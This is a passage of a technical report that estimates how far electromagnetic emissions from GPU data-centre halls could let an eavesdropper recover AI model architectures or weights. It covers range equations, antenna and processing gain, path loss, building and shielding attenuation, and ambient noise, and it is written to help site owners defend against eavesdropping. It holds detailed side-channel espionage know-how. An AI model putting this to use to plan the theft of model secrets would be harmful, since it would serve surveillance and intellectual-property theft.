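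This reveals information about the weights by narrowing thousands of possibilities to a dozen or fewer. But the conditions were very favourable. Averaging 500 aligned traces improves the signal-to-noise ratio by up to 27 dB, and the attacker would need to know all the inputs and most of the neighbouring weights. Even so, the method clearly identified only one of the three weights, in a model with about a billion. Distance also mattered, since 1 million traces at 25 cm, without the glass, gave a better result than 2 million at 1 m.

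Horvath and colleagues estimate that an attacker who didn't already know the other seven weights would have to search up to 2^44 combinations, about 18 trillion, for each weight. The attacker would also have to hold the contribution of those seven weights constant across traces. That is hard with a language model because it converts each token into a fixed list of numbers that a user can't adjust individually. Horvath and colleagues conclude that exploiting the leakage at this distance is "not yet practical", and that metal shielding would stop it.

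### From one desktop to a hall

All the experiments at a distance used consumer cards in desktop computers. A data-centre accelerator differs in where its memory is and how much data it moves, and it sits in a metal server inside a metal rack. A desktop case with a translucent panel gives an eavesdropper close to the best conditions. The effect of an all-metal desktop case is only a rough guide to that of a rack, which has more layers of metal but also many openings for air and cables.

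The workloads differ too. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, the cards processed between 64 and 784 images at a time, so the networks ran slowly enough for individual layers to stand out. A data-centre accelerator that generates text can finish a layer in a fraction of a millisecond, which leaves much less signal per layer. They also recorded larger language models, including Llama, and could see a pattern in the signal, but did not report how accurately they could reconstruct those models.

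Emissions from training might be easier to interpret than those from text generation, because each layer takes longer to compute and a run repeats nearly the same sequence of operations for weeks. None of these experiments recorded a large training run.

Each experiment also involved only one GPU. In a hall, thousands of others would add their emissions to the same recording, and a large model runs across many GPUs, so the emissions from any one of them may not reveal the whole architecture. Xiao and colleagues leave this case to future work. Zhan and colleagues noticed that the clocks of two similar cards can differ slightly in frequency, which helps to separate their signals.

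An attacker would need to know a good deal about the target's hardware and software beforehand. When Xiao and colleagues trained their program on one generation of cards and tested it on another, its accuracy for layers averaged 70.5%. When they switched the software package that ran the networks from PyTorch to TensorFlow, accuracy fell to 66.9%, but training on both packages restored it. In the website experiment, a classifier trained on recordings made under Linux was right only 4.3% of the time under Windows, on the same card. An attacker targeting an AI developer could probably buy or rent the same accelerators, but the software that runs a leading model is often private and changes frequently.

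The program that Xiao and colleagues trained recognizes only the types of layers and settings that were in its training data. A developer's most valuable architectural secrets are likely to be the parts that nobody else uses, and the program would tend to misidentify those as types it was trained on. It could still reveal the general size and layout of the model.

The equipment is the main reason to expect longer ranges than the published ones. Xiao and colleagues' receiver and antenna fit in a 20-litre backpack, and their program needed only one inference. An intelligence service that rented a building next to the site could install a much larger antenna and record for months. If it could align 100 runs of the same model, its range in open space could grow up to tenfold. Nobody appears to have tested this for recovering architectures, and the varied requests that reach a busy AI service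 would make alignment difficult. Still, 6 m is not a safe upper limit on the distance from which an architecture could be recovered, even from a desktop computer.

Some of these differences would increase the range in a hall and others would reduce it, so the published distances are neither upper nor lower limits for a hall. They are most useful as starting points for a calculation. Each gives a distance at which a known secret was recovered from a known type of machine, and a site can add its own losses, noise and assumptions about the eavesdropper. Ranges for emissions that planted software modulates on purpose instead measure how far a deliberate transmission carries.

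| Secret | Distance | Obstacle | Conditions and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 50 websites is open | 6 m, the limit of the room | Computer case only | Zhan and colleagues: two consumer cards; 78.3% and 93.2% correct |
| Layers of two known image networks | 2 m | None, or 16 cm of drywall | Liang and colleagues: one consumer card; main layers identified by eye |
| Architecture of an unseen network | 5 m; 7 m | Computer case only | Xiao and colleagues: program trained on the same card model; over 86.7% of the recording labelled correctly at 5 m, 42.3% at 7 m |
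| Architecture of an unseen network | Probably about 1 m | Wood, glass or concrete | Xiao and colleagues: same card model; about 96% labelled correctly |
| Architecture | Over 10 m | None mentioned | Xiao and colleagues: preliminary test with a larger antenna; no accuracy given |
| One weight of a language model | 1 m | Glass | Horvath and colleagues: inputs and seven neighbouring weights known, 2 million traces; correct value ranked 1st, 5th and 12th in three attempts |
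| All 288 weights of one small layer | At the chip | None | Horvath and colleagues: embedded module, inputs chosen by the attacker; all recovered |

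## How a signal level becomes a range estimate

To apply a published range to another site, an analyst needs a formula that relates distance to signal strength, antennas, noise and obstacles. Kuhn published one in 2005. He wanted to know how weak a display's emissions must be so that an eavesdropper at a given distance can't read the screen, so he fixed the distance and solved for the emission level. An analyst who can measure or assume the emission level can solve the same formula for the distance.

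### The range equation

Kuhn's formula for the eavesdropper's signal-to-noise ratio is

S/N = (E · G_a · G_p) / (a_d · a_w · E_n · f_r)

Here E is the field strength at a short reference distance d₀, where a laboratory can measure it. Kuhn used the highest value that a test standard would permit. The eavesdropper's antenna multiplies the signal by its gain G_a, and combining repetitions multiplies it by the processing gain G_p. The path from d₀ to the eavesdropper weakens the signal by a factor a_d, and walls and other obstacles weaken it by a factor a_w. The receiver must distinguish the signal from radio noise of field strength E_n, which it increases by its own noise factor f_r.

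In decibels, the products become sums:

SNR = E + G_a + G_p − a_d − a_w − E_n − f_r

In free space the field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so a_d is 20·log₁₀(d/d₀). Let SNR_min be the lowest ratio at which the eavesdropper can still recover the secret. Everything except the distance loss then combines into a margin M, and the range follows from it:

M = E + G_a + G_p − a_w − E_n − f_r − SNR_min

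d = d₀ · 10^(M/20)

Each 20 dB therefore changes the range tenfold, and each 6 dB doubles or halves it, whichever term the decibels come from. For example, shielding that removes 20 dB offsets an antenna that adds 20 dB.

Kuhn's figures for displays show how the terms combine. He allowed an emission of 41 dBµV/m at 1 m, an antenna gain of 16 dB, a processing gain of 15 dB, 5 dB for walls, noise of 27 dBµV/m and a receiver noise factor of 10 dB, and he set SNR_min at 0 dB. These values give a margin of 30 dB and a range of about 32 m, which differs from the 30 m he started from only by rounding. In a city he expected 10 dB more noise, which shortens the range to 10 m.

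The choice of SNR_min affects the range estimate as much as any measurement does. In the talk that accompanied his paper, Kuhn put the threshold for readable text at about 10 dB, and judged that below 0 dB neither a person nor a program could recognize it. He used 0 dB to be safe, which gave a range of 32 m. With 10 dB, the same calculation would give 10 m. A model's architecture, its weights and a key each need their own threshold, but none seems to have been published for a GPU hall.

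The signal and the noise must also be given for the same bandwidth. Noise power grows in proportion to bandwidth, while a steady tone has the same power however wide the band. Zajic and colleagues made some of their measurements in a band 1 Hz wide, where the noise is 60 dB lower than in a 1 MHz band. In free space, this lets a listener detect a steady tone from 1,000 times as far away. But a 1 Hz band can only follow changes that take about a second or longer, so a listener can detect a carrier from very far away and still be unable to follow the activity of a chip that finishes a layer in milliseconds.

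Where the source strength is unknown, a site can start from a published experiment. If an attack worked at distance d₁, and conditions at the site differ by ΔM decibels in the eavesdropper's favour, the estimate becomes

d₂ = d₁ · 10^(ΔM/20)

Xiao and colleagues recovered architectures at up to 6 m. If a server and its rack weakened the signal by 20 dB more than their desktop case did, and nothing else changed, the range would drop to 60 cm. If a larger antenna and more recordings then added 40 dB, the range would rise to 60 m. Both figures are illustrative, but they show why quoting the 6 m without the test conditions is risky.

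Kuhn treated noise and attenuation as random quantities because both vary widely between places. He aimed to keep the signal-to-noise ratio low enough with sufficient probability, not in every conceivable case. A range estimate should also include a probability, or at least a low and a high value for each uncertain term.

When Kuhn wrote, there was no public standard for emission security. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio, has since published one, *Test methods and guide against information leaks through unintentional electromagnetic emissions* (2011), which is still in force. It has an appendix on estimating the distance at which information might leak.

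The equation assumes a passive listener, who only receives what the equipment emits by itself, so it does not cover leakage induced from outside, as in *Injected and Leaked* (Yan, Shao and colleagues, 2026).

### Antenna gain

An antenna has gain because it favours some directions over others. Engineers state gain in dBi, decibels relative to an imaginary antenna that receives equally well from all directions. The compact antennas that laboratories use for interference tests have a gain of about 2 to 6 dBi, according to Kuhn.

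More gain requires a larger antenna, but an eavesdropper who wants to stay unnoticed needs one small enough to hide. Kuhn's practical limit was a group of antennas for 350 MHz with a gain of about 16 dBi. Kuhn (2003), *Compromising emanations*, gives its size as roughly 1.3 m by 1.1 m by 0.4 m, small enough to fit behind a window or inside a small van. It has 10 dB more gain than a 6 dBi test antenna, which about triples the free-space range.

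Each doubling of the number of antennas in the group adds only 2.5 to 2.8 dB, so another 10 dB would take about 14 times as many. A van can't hold that many, but a rented building might. The assumed gain of 16 dBi is therefore reasonable for a street or a car park, but too low for a neighbouring property that an intelligence service controls.

The antenna gain also depends on frequency. Kuhn estimates that doubling the frequency allows 5 to 6 dB more gain in the same space. A GPU core clock near 2.5 GHz is almost three doublings above 350 MHz, which would bring the gain to about 30 dBi. At a quiet site this doesn't lengthen the range much, because the antenna's own thermal noise sets the limit there above about 200 MHz. The equivalent field strength of that noise rises by 20 dB for each tenfold increase in frequency. Between 350 MHz and 2.5 GHz it rises by 17 dB, which cancels the extra gain.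 A range estimate for a higher frequency therefore has to adjust both the gain and the noise.

The higher gain does provide a narrower beam, which picks up less interference from other directions and fewer of the other machines in the hall. At low frequencies, the tones of voltage regulators have wavelengths of about a kilometre, so no portable antenna can be large enough to have much gain.

### Processing gain

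When someone adds N aligned recordings of the same signal, its voltage grows N times and its power N² times. The power of independent noise grows only N times. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by a factor of N, which gives

G_p = 10·log₁₀ N (in dB)

Kuhn demonstrated the effect of averaging by receiving a display's signal from 3 m away and having a program recognize the text. The program read the text almost perfectly when he averaged 256 frames, but it made errors in most of the longer words when he averaged 16, which gives 12 dB less gain. In free space, 12 dB corresponds to a factor of four in distance.

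The number of repetitions needed grows with the square of the free-space range, so doubling the range takes four times as many, a gain of 6 dB. An eavesdropper who needs one day of recording at 50 m would need four days at 100 m and 100 days at 500 m, provided the target behaves the same way throughout.

The formula also requires that the signal repeats exactly, that the recordings line up and that the noise is different each time. A display meets the first condition well, since its picture may stay the same for minutes. In Kuhn's example, a laser printer seldom prints the same page at predictable intervals, but its lines are so close together that neighbouring ones are almost identical. An eavesdropper could average 16 of them, for a gain of 12 dB, and still read the text.

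*Emission Security Limits for Compromising Emanations Using Electromagnetic Emanation Security Channel Analysis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2013) proposes separate emission limits for periodic and aperiodic signals. Emissions from GPU computation fall between the two, because the operations often repeat while the data changes.

Misaligned recordings blur the signal. If the timing errors are random, with a standard deviation of σ seconds, a rhythm of frequency f loses about

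171 · (f·σ)² dB

A timing error of a tenth of a cycle weakens the averaged signal by less than 2 dB, but an error of half a cycle weakens it by 43 dB, which cancels the gain from averaging 20,000 repetitions. With timing errors of a microsecond, averaging preserves patterns that last milliseconds almost unchanged but removes anything faster than about a million changes a second. This makes the outline of an architecture easier to recover than the numbers inside it. For displays, Kuhn calculated that averaging works only if the eavesdropper knows the refresh rate to within about one part in 10 million to one part in 100 million.

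Noise that repeats along with the signal doesn't average away. If a fraction ρ of the noise power is the same in every recording, the gain becomes

G_p = 10·log₁₀[N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)]

The gain can't exceed 10·log₁₀(1/ρ), however large N gets, where ρ is the fraction of the noise that repeats. If 1% of the noise repeats, the limit is 20 dB. In an AI hall, GPUs working in step on the same job are an obvious source of repeating noise.

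### Inference

During inference the weights stay fixed and the inputs change. The effect on processing gain depends on which secret the eavesdropper wants.

A language model runs every token through the same layers, most of which have the same design. A model with 80 identical layers produces nearly the same pattern of memory traffic 80 times per token, which could yield up to 19 dB of gain from a single pass. In a busy service, though, requests of different lengths constantly arrive and finish, and the amount of earlier text the model must process keeps growing. Both change the timing of each pass, so the real gain would be smaller.

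Plain averaging over different inputs does not recover the weights, because the emission from a multiplication depends on the weight and the input together. Averaging keeps what the traces have in common, such as when each layer starts, and removes the small variations that could reveal a weight. The guess-and-check method of Horvath and colleagues therefore needs known inputs. With that method, evidence still accumulates roughly in proportion to the number of traces, N, so 10·log₁₀ N remains a fair upper estimate of the gain.

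The test at 1 m used 2 million traces, which corresponds to a processing gain of 63 dB. In free space, that gain would increase the range by a factor of about 1,400. Even so, only one of three weights was clearly identified. The contribution of a single weight must therefore start far below the noise, and a large processing gain does not by itself imply a long range.

Two features of GPUs help to explain this. GPUs run calculations in groups of 32 or 64 parallel threads, so the emissions from one multiplication mix with those from many others. According to Horvath and colleagues, a given calculation also may not happen in the same clock cycle in every run, which scatters the leakage over several cycles. Both depart from the ideal conditions behind the formula, even when the probe is held at the chip.

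### Training

Training is more regular than inference. A 100-day run with 10-second steps has 864,000 steps, which would give a processing gain of 59 dB if they all lined up. Interruptions, restarts and small differences between steps would reduce this gain. Even so, a long training run probably offers an eavesdropper more gain than a busy inference service does, if the goal is to learn whether the hall is training a model or how the model's layers are arranged.

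The weights don't repeat in this way, because every training step changes them. A recording from the first week contains information about values that have been replaced by the last week. Within a single step, each weight stays fixed while the hall processes a batch of text, often millions of tokens, so there is plenty of repetition. To use it, however, an eavesdropper would need to know the training data, the order in which the GPUs process it, and the outputs of all the earlier layers, which also depend on unknown weights.

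Late in a run, the weights usually change little from step to step, so recordings from many steps might reveal their approximate values to someone who had all that information. Nobody appears to have tested this. On present evidence, it makes sense to assume a high processing gain for training when estimating the range for activity or architecture, and a much lower gain for weights.

Kuhn's 15 dB allowance for displays should be reconsidered before it is used in either case. It corresponds to 32 frames, and he argued that someone who sees nothing usable after 32 frames would struggle to aim the antenna and find the right frequency and timing. That is plausible for a person listening to an office for an afternoon, but the argument is weaker for an organisation that can study the same type of GPU in its own laboratory and record the same hall for months.

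### Measured losses over the first few metres

Zajic and colleagues, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tested how computer emissions fade with distance. They measured the signal at distances from 25 cm to 3 m while the development board described earlier ran a program that alternated between two kinds of instruction.

At 215 kHz they were deep in the near field and expected the magnetic field to fall with the cube of the distance, as it does around a small loop of current. The measurements didn't fit. They got a good match by adding a second kind of source, a short wire, whose magnetic field falls with the square of the distance. The received power then follows

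P(r) ∝ 1/r⁴ + 1/r⁶

where r is in metres. Between 25 cm and 3 m this amounts to a loss of about 55 dB, compared with 22 dB in free space. The same model also fitted at 70 and 150 kHz. At 215 kHz the near field extends to about 220 m, so the formula can give a rough idea of the loss at a fence. From 25 cm to 100 m it comes to about 116 dB. Anyone who applied the free-space formula to a measurement at 25 cm would therefore overstate the strength at 100 m by about 64 dB. Through the air, low-frequency signals of this kind should therefore be weak at the edge of most sites, although cables can carry them much farther.

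The clock harmonics at about 1 GHz and 2.6 GHz, received with a 9 dBi antenna, followed the free-space law. The sidebands were 20 to 30 dB weaker than the harmonic but still 20 to 30 dB above the measuring system's noise, and the researchers could detect them at up to 3 m.

That was the longest distance they measured, and the signals would have reached farther. In free space, a sideband that is 20 dB above the noise at 3 m stays above it until 30 m, with the same receiver and no additional interference. A real workload would be harder to detect because its rhythm is less regular. The experiment supports the distance term in the range equation at gigahertz frequencies, but its 3 m figure should not be used to estimate how far away a GPU's emissions can be detected.

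### Losses near the ground and indoors

Engineers describe how steeply a signal fades with a path-loss exponent n. The distance term becomes 10·n·log₁₀(d/d₀), and the range is

d = d₀ · 10^(M/(10n))

In free space n is 2. A higher exponent shortens the range and also makes it less sensitive to everything else in the equation.

| Where this slope applies | Loss per tenfold distance | Effect of 20 dB on range | Repetitions needed to double the range |
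|---|---|---|---|
| Free space | 20 dB | 10 times | 4 times as many |
| Industrial hall, view blocked | 28 dB | 5.2 times | 7 times as many |
| Office floor with walls | 33 dB | 4 times | 10 times as many |
| Near the ground, beyond the breakpoint | 40 dB | 3.2 times | 16 times as many |
| Near field of a small current loop | 60 dB | 2.2 times | 64 times as many |

Outdoors, the ground causes the steeper loss. A receiver picks up one wave directly and another reflected from the ground. Far away, the two travel almost the same distance, and because reflection reverses the second wave, they largely cancel. ITU's *Propagation data and prediction methods for the planning of short-range outdoor radiocommunication* (2023), which the ITU's 2025 edition has since replaced, gives the distance at which this begins:

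R_bp = 4·h₁·h₂/λ

Here h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas and λ is the wavelength. The loss grows by 20 dB for each tenfold increase in distance up to this breakpoint, and by 40 dB beyond it.

For a source and an antenna that are both 2 m above the ground, the breakpoint is about 53 m away at 1 GHz and 133 m at 2.5 GHz. If the eavesdropper moves to a window 10 m up, the breakpoint moves out to 267 m and 667 m. Many sites have their fence closer than that, so they can't rely on the ground to weaken gigahertz signals. The ground can even help the eavesdropper, because the direct and reflected waves may add before the breakpoint. The ITU's lower bound for the loss there is 6 dB below the free-space value, which doubles the range.

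Buildings between the two antennas increase the exponent. For paths below rooftop height without a line of sight, the same recommendation gives an exponent of 4 between high-rise buildings and about 3 in residential areas. But an eavesdropper will look for a place with a clear view. The ITU based its model for antennas near street level on measurements in two British cities, where half of the paths had a line of sight at 44 m and a tenth had one at 276 m. At an isolated site on flat land, many more paths would have a line of sight.

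Indoor exponents vary widely. Kuhn cited an older ITU model with exponents of 3.3 for an office floor at 900 MHz, 2 for large open rooms and 1.8 for corridors, which guide the wave. ITU's *Propagation data and prediction methods for the planning of indoor radiocommunication systems* (2025) gives 2.39 for offices and 2.80 for industrial spaces where something blocks the line of sight. It also says that walls and obstacles can increase the exponent to about 4. The only value it lists for a data centre is close to 2, but it was measured at 300 GHz, more than a hundred times the frequency of a GPU's core clock.

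These exponents come from fitting a line to measurements over a span of distances, such as 3 to 110 m for blocked paths in industrial spaces, and the line may not match the free-space loss at 1 m. At 1 GHz, the ITU's formula for such a path gives a median loss of about 80 dB over 100 m, which is 7 dB more than free space. Applying the exponent of 2.80 from the free-space loss at 1 m would instead give 16 dB more than free space. The 9 dB difference would roughly halve the estimated range and make the site look safer than it is.

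Another easy mistake is to count walls twice. Path-loss exponents for blocked paths already include the average effect of the obstructions, so an estimate should either use such an exponent or start with the free-space loss and add the loss from each wall. The second method is easier to check because staff know their own site's walls, and it doesn't rely on an average from unfamiliar buildings.

Averages are also the wrong basis for a security estimate. The ITU's figures are medians, and for blocked industrial paths the losses vary around them with a standard deviation of 5.7 dB. Lee and colleagues measured indoor emissions between 200 and 1,000 MHz and also found that the total attenuation followed a statistical distribution.

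An eavesdropper can move around until the signal is strong. In the ITU model for antennas near street level, a tenth of the places without a line of sight receive a signal at least 9 dB stronger than the median. If the signal loses 40 dB for each tenfold increase in distance, an extra 9 dB extends the range by about 70%. With a line of sight, the best tenth of places gain almost 8 dB over the median, which multiplies the free-space range by 2.5. These favourable places are the ones to use in the estimate for a site that can't inspect every nearby window and parked van.

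## What racks, walls and ambient radio noise take away

In the range equation, obstacles weaken the signal by a_w, and the radio noise at the eavesdropper's antenna sets the level the signal must exceed. Both vary between sites by 10 dB or more, and losses in buildings vary by several tens of dB.

### Server cases and racks

Sheet metal lets almost nothing through at the frequencies of GPU clocks. For a good conductor, ITU's *Effects of building materials and structures on radio-wave propagation* (2025) gives an absorption in decibels per metre of

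A = 545.8 · √(σ·f)

where σ is the conductivity in siemens per metre and f the frequency in gigahertz. With the ITU's value for metal, 10 million siemens per metre, one millimetre absorbs about 1,700 dB at 1 GHz. At 300 kHz, where voltage regulators switch, it absorbs only about 30 dB, so there the thickness of the metal matters.

Cases leak gigahertz signals through their air vents, cable holes and the gaps between panels. Engineers use a rule of thumb for a narrow slot of length L that is shorter than half a wavelength:

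S ≈ 20·log₁₀(λ / 2L)

A slot 6 mm long therefore leaves about 40 dB of shielding at 250 MHz, 20 dB at 2.5 GHz and 12 dB at 6 GHz. A slot's length matters much more than its width, so a hairline seam that runs 6 cm between two screws leaves almost no shielding at 2.5 GHz. A panel with many holes also leaks more than a panel with one.

No published figures seem to exist for the signal loss in a fully equipped AI rack. An estimate that starts from a compliance report already accounts for the loss from the server's case, because the interference limits apply to the complete product. The rack may add some loss, but its doors are usually perforated for cooling air, and cables that leave the case can act as antennas. Without a measurement, the cautious value for the rack's loss is 0 dB.

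### From the hall to the outside

Rows of metal racks block and reflect signals crossing the hall. According to Andrew's *Data Centers*, a mobile signal that is strong in the car park is gone by the second row of racks. Path losses are the same in both directions, so the claim would also apply to signals leaving the hall. It is weak evidence, though, because Andrew sells equipment for indoor mobile coverage and gives no measurements. An eavesdropper outside would probably best receive emissions from the racks along the outer wall, because no other rows block them.

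Signal strength also changes over short distances indoors. Kuhn cites differences of up to 20 dB within a metre at VHF (30 to 300 MHz), which matched his own experience with handheld antennas in offices. At 900 MHz, he cites extra losses of 9, 19 and 24 dB when one, two or three floors separate the antennas. These losses matter for a hall that shares its building with other tenants.

For walls, the ITU's recommendation on materials has another formula:

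A = 1,636 · σ/√ε

Here ε is the relative permittivity, which describes how the material responds to an electric field. For concrete, ε is 5.24, and conductivity rises with frequency. A 20 cm concrete wall absorbs about 7 dB at 1 GHz, 14 dB at 2.5 GHz and 27 dB at 6 GHz. Brick of the same thickness absorbs 4 to 5 dB over that range, and a 1 cm pane of plain glass absorbs less than 0.5 dB.

Absorption is only part of the loss through a wall. Kuhn cites a loss of 3.8 dB for a double plasterboard wall, although plasterboard itself should absorb well under 1 dB at 1 GHz. Reflections and whatever is inside the wall presumably account for the rest. For a 20 cm concrete block wall he cites 7 dB, in line with the ITU's formula at 1 GHz.

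A whole building has windows, doors and several possible paths, so adding up its walls can mislead. For VHF, Kuhn cites losses mostly between 5 and 45 dB. ITU's *Prediction of building entry loss* (2023) provides a statistical model for 80 MHz to 100 GHz. It predicts the loss on the way in, which equals the loss on the way out. The loss that a fraction P of cases do not exceed is

L(P) = 10·log₁₀(10^(A/10) + 10^(B/10) + 0.5)

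For a traditional building at 1 GHz and a horizontal path, A is 12.6 + 9.6z and B is 9.1 + 4.5z, where z is the number of standard deviations from the median. At the 10th percentile, z is −1.28. The model uses separate constants for thermally efficient buildings, which contain materials such as metal-coated glass and foil-backed panels. The table shows the results in decibels.

| Frequency | Traditional: lowest tenth / median / highest tenth | Thermally efficient: lowest tenth / median / highest tenth |
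|---|---|---|
| 100 MHz | 6 / 14 / 23 | 28 / 40 / 53 |
| 1 GHz | 6 / 14 / 25 | 17 / 31 / 47 |
| 2.5 GHz | 6 / 15 / 28 | 17 / 31 / 48 |
| 6 GHz | 6 / 17 / 30 | 17 / 32 / 52 |

It is hard to say which column fits a data centre. ITU's *Compilation of measurement data relating to building entry loss* (2019) lists measurements in homes, offices and university buildings, and a windowless hall with metal cladding is unlike most of these. Such a hall may well block at least as much signal as a thermally efficient building. But the ITU warns that poorly insulated windows can put an otherwise efficient building in the other class, and large air intakes or loading doors could have the same effect on a hall.

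### Why a cautious estimate uses the low end

Kuhn thought it unwise for a protection standard to assume more signal loss than occurs in the lowest tenth of cases. He put that at about 5 dB, the loss in one or two walls. The ITU's model, built on much more data, gives almost the same value for traditional buildings at all four frequencies.

At 1 GHz, the median entry loss for traditional buildings is almost 9 dB above the 10th percentile. An estimate based on the median would therefore understate the free-space range by a factor of 2.7 for a building at the 10th percentile. For thermally efficient buildings, the difference is 14 dB, and the range would be understated by a factor of five.

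In a large hall, an eavesdropper who wants a key from any one of many similar machines can also pick the one that leaks most. If the losses of 1,000 racks varied as widely as in the model, ten racks would have losses in the lowest 1%, where a traditional building weakens a 1 GHz signal by only about 1 dB. This overstates the problem, because part of the model's spread comes from differences between buildings.

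A site's owner can replace these general statistics with measurements of the building itself. Holloway, Young and Koepke carried radio transmitters through twelve large buildings and placed receivers outside. They were studying radio communication for emergency services, but their signals travelled outward, as a hall's emissions do. An owner could do the same in an empty hall, measuring at several frequencies and from every side that an outsider can reach, and use the lowest losses found. The racks will change the result, so the survey is worth repeating once they are in place.

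### Shielded rooms and their weak points

A purpose-built shielded room weakens emissions far more than ordinary walls do. Kuhn calculates that 60 dB of shielding is enough to protect equipment that meets the Class B limits from an eavesdropper 30 m away. Protecting it from someone just outside the room, at 30 cm, takes another 40 dB, and the total of 100 dB matches an NSA specification for shielded enclosures. By the same reasoning, equipment at the looser Class A limits needs 70 dB at 30 m and 110 dB at 30 cm. Kuhn's figures come from display signals and do not cover low-frequency magnetic fields.

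Builders weld the steel when a room must keep about 100 dB of shielding for many years. Bolted panels are easier to move but need more maintenance, and they suit levels nearer 50 dB.

In either kind of room, the openings decide how much shielding the room really has. Albatross Projects, which makes shielded rooms, designs its components on the understanding that the weakest one sets the limit. Simple arithmetic shows why. If each part of the shield covers a share a_i of its surface and has a loss of L_i, the average loss at short wavelengths is roughly

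L = −10·log₁₀ Σ a_i · 10^(−L_i/10)

If a hall has 2,000 m² of shielding rated at 100 dB and a 2 m² door is open, the door makes up a thousandth of the surface and the average attenuation falls to 30 dB. If the door is closed but its worn seal gives only 40 dB, the average is 70 dB. Someone facing the door receives a stronger signal than the average suggests.

Acceptance tests concentrate on these places. *Shielding Effectiveness Test Points*, part of a specification for shielded buildings, requires tests at least every 10 feet (3 m) along the joints between steel panels. It also lists the shield's corners, doors, door handles, filter housings and treated penetrations as test points. At each point, the tester sweeps the area within 60 cm.

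Cooling is the hardest part of shielding an AI hall because it needs large openings for air or many pipes for liquid. Air can pass through a metal honeycomb, whose narrow, deep cells block waves much longer than the cells are wide. In theory, a cell 5 mm wide and 25 mm deep weakens signals at GPU clock frequencies by more than 100 dB, but a wire later pushed through the cell can carry the signal out. Metal pipes need a continuous electrical bond to the shield where they cross it, and power and data cables need their own treatment.

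A shield can lose most of its effect without visible damage. Door seals wear, contact surfaces corrode and contractors drill holes. An estimate should use the latest measurement of the finished room, with its doors, filters and cooling in place, rather than the panels' rating.

### Converting radio noise to field strength

Once the signal is outside, a receiver has to distinguish it from the noise that the antenna picks up. ITU's *Radio noise* (2021), whose 2024 edition keeps the same constants, describes this noise by a noise figure F_a, the ratio in decibels of the received noise power to the thermal noise power of a resistor at 290 K (17 °C). At 0 dB, the antenna picks up as much noise as the resistor produces.

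Man-made noise comes from electrical machinery, power lines, vehicle ignition and other electronics. Its median outdoors, between 0.3 and 250 MHz, is

F_am = c − 27.7·log₁₀ f

with f in megahertz. The constant c is 76.8 for a city, 72.5 for a residential area and 67.2 for a rural area. To compare the noise with an emission, an analyst converts it to a field strength in dBµV/m:

E_n = F_a + 20·log₁₀ f + 10·log₁₀ b − 95.5

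Here b is the receiver's bandwidth in hertz. The last constant is for a short vertical antenna above the ground, the type the ITU's noise levels apply to. In a city at 100 MHz, F_am is 76.8 − 55.4 = 21.4 dB. In the 120 kHz band that test laboratories use, the noise field strength is therefore 21.4 + 40 + 50.8 − 95.5, or about 17 dBµV/m. The table gives the other values in the same unit and bandwidth.

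| Frequency | City | Residential | Rural | Thermal noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 MHz | 21 | 16 | 11 | −15 |
| 100 MHz | 17 | 12 | 7 | −5 |
| 250 MHz | 14 | 9 | 4 | 3 |

Far from any machinery, radio noise from our galaxy sets a lower limit on ambient noise. At 100 MHz it is about 1 dBµV/m, 6 dB below the median for a rural area.

The receiver adds noise of its own. If the antenna and its cable lose nothing, the ITU's formula for the total, in plain ratios rather than decibels, is

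f = f_a − 1 + f_r

where f_r is the receiver's noise factor. Kuhn's range equation multiplies the two kinds of noise instead, which is correct only when the outside noise is purely thermal. In a city at 100 MHz, with Kuhn's receiver (f_r = 10), the ITU's formula gives a total of 21.7 dB and multiplication gives 31.4 dB. The multiplied figure makes the eavesdropper's reception look almost 10 dB worse than it is, and would cut the estimated free-space range to about a third. Below about 200 MHz, an estimate should use the sum.

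Noise also varies with time and place. In a city, it is at least 6.7 dB below the median during the quietest tenth of times, and at least 8.4 dB below in the quietest tenth of places. If these variations are independent, as the ITU assumes, the combined lowest tenth is at least about 11 dB below the median, which is roughly the typical noise level of a rural area. An eavesdropper who can choose the spot and wait for a quiet hour may therefore find rural noise levels in a city.

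Local noise can also exceed the published medians. RSGB (2017), a report from Britain's national society for radio amateurs, describes a growing number of residential sources that emit broadband noise around the clock. A site should not count on such noise to mask its emissions, because it can stop whenever a neighbour replaces a faulty power supply.

Most of these figures are for outdoor antennas. Kuhn points out that walls may weaken outside noise for an eavesdropper inside the target's building. The ITU has only a few indoor measurements, made in Europe between 2005 and 2007. At 210 and 425 MHz, the median noise was 14 to 16 dB above thermal noise in city buildings and 3 to 5 dB above it in residential ones. An apartment may therefore be a better place to eavesdrop from than an office at the same distance.

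### City and rural sites

At 100 MHz, the median noise in a rural area is almost 10 dB lower than in a city. In free space, a rural receiver can therefore pick up the same emission from about three times as far away, which makes the area within range nine times as large.

A rural campus usually has more than enough land to make up for its lower ambient radio noise. Suppose the nearest public street is 15 m from the racks of a GPU hall in a city, and the fence of a rural campus is 500 m from its racks. The extra distance weakens the signal by about 30 dB and the noise is 10 dB lower, so an eavesdropper's signal-to-noise ratio is about 20 dB lower at the campus fence than on the city street. If the fence were only 40 m from the racks, the ratio would be slightly higher there than on the street.

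The extra land helps only if it lies within the controlled distance, and open country has fewer neighbours who might notice a strange antenna.

The difference in radio noise between city and countryside shrinks at higher frequencies. The ITU says that man-made noise is quite low above about 1 GHz, where only the stronger impulses exceed the receiver's threshold. Thermal noise, which is the same in both places, corresponds to 15 dBµV/m at 1 GHz and 23 dBµV/m at 2.5 GHz in the same 120 kHz bandwidth. Apart from interference by radio services, a city therefore protects a GPU's clock signals little better than the countryside does, and nearly all the difference in protection comes from land and shielding.

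### Broadcast and mobile signals

The ITU's noise levels leave out broadcasters, mobile networks and other radio services. These signals are much stronger than the noise, but each occupies only its own band. A broadcast signal of 55 dBµV/m is 38 dB above typical city noise at 100 MHz and can mask a weak emission on the same channel. It gives no protection in an unused channel a few megahertz away if the receiver is good.

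Digital equipment emits over a wide range of frequencies, so an eavesdropper can look for a gap between radio stations. Kuhn expects eavesdroppers to do this and to filter out strong narrowband stations. Gaps are harder to find for a signal that needs a lot of bandwidth, such as the 50 MHz he suggests for a display, but the slow activity pattern of a GPU can fit into a much narrower gap.

Some of the protection from ambient radio noise varies over time. The core clock of the RTX 4090, at 2,565 MHz, is in a band that mobile phones in much of Europe use to transmit to their base stations. A nearby phone could mask the clock's emissions, but the band may be almost silent at night. A network operator can also change how it uses its frequencies without telling nearby data centres.

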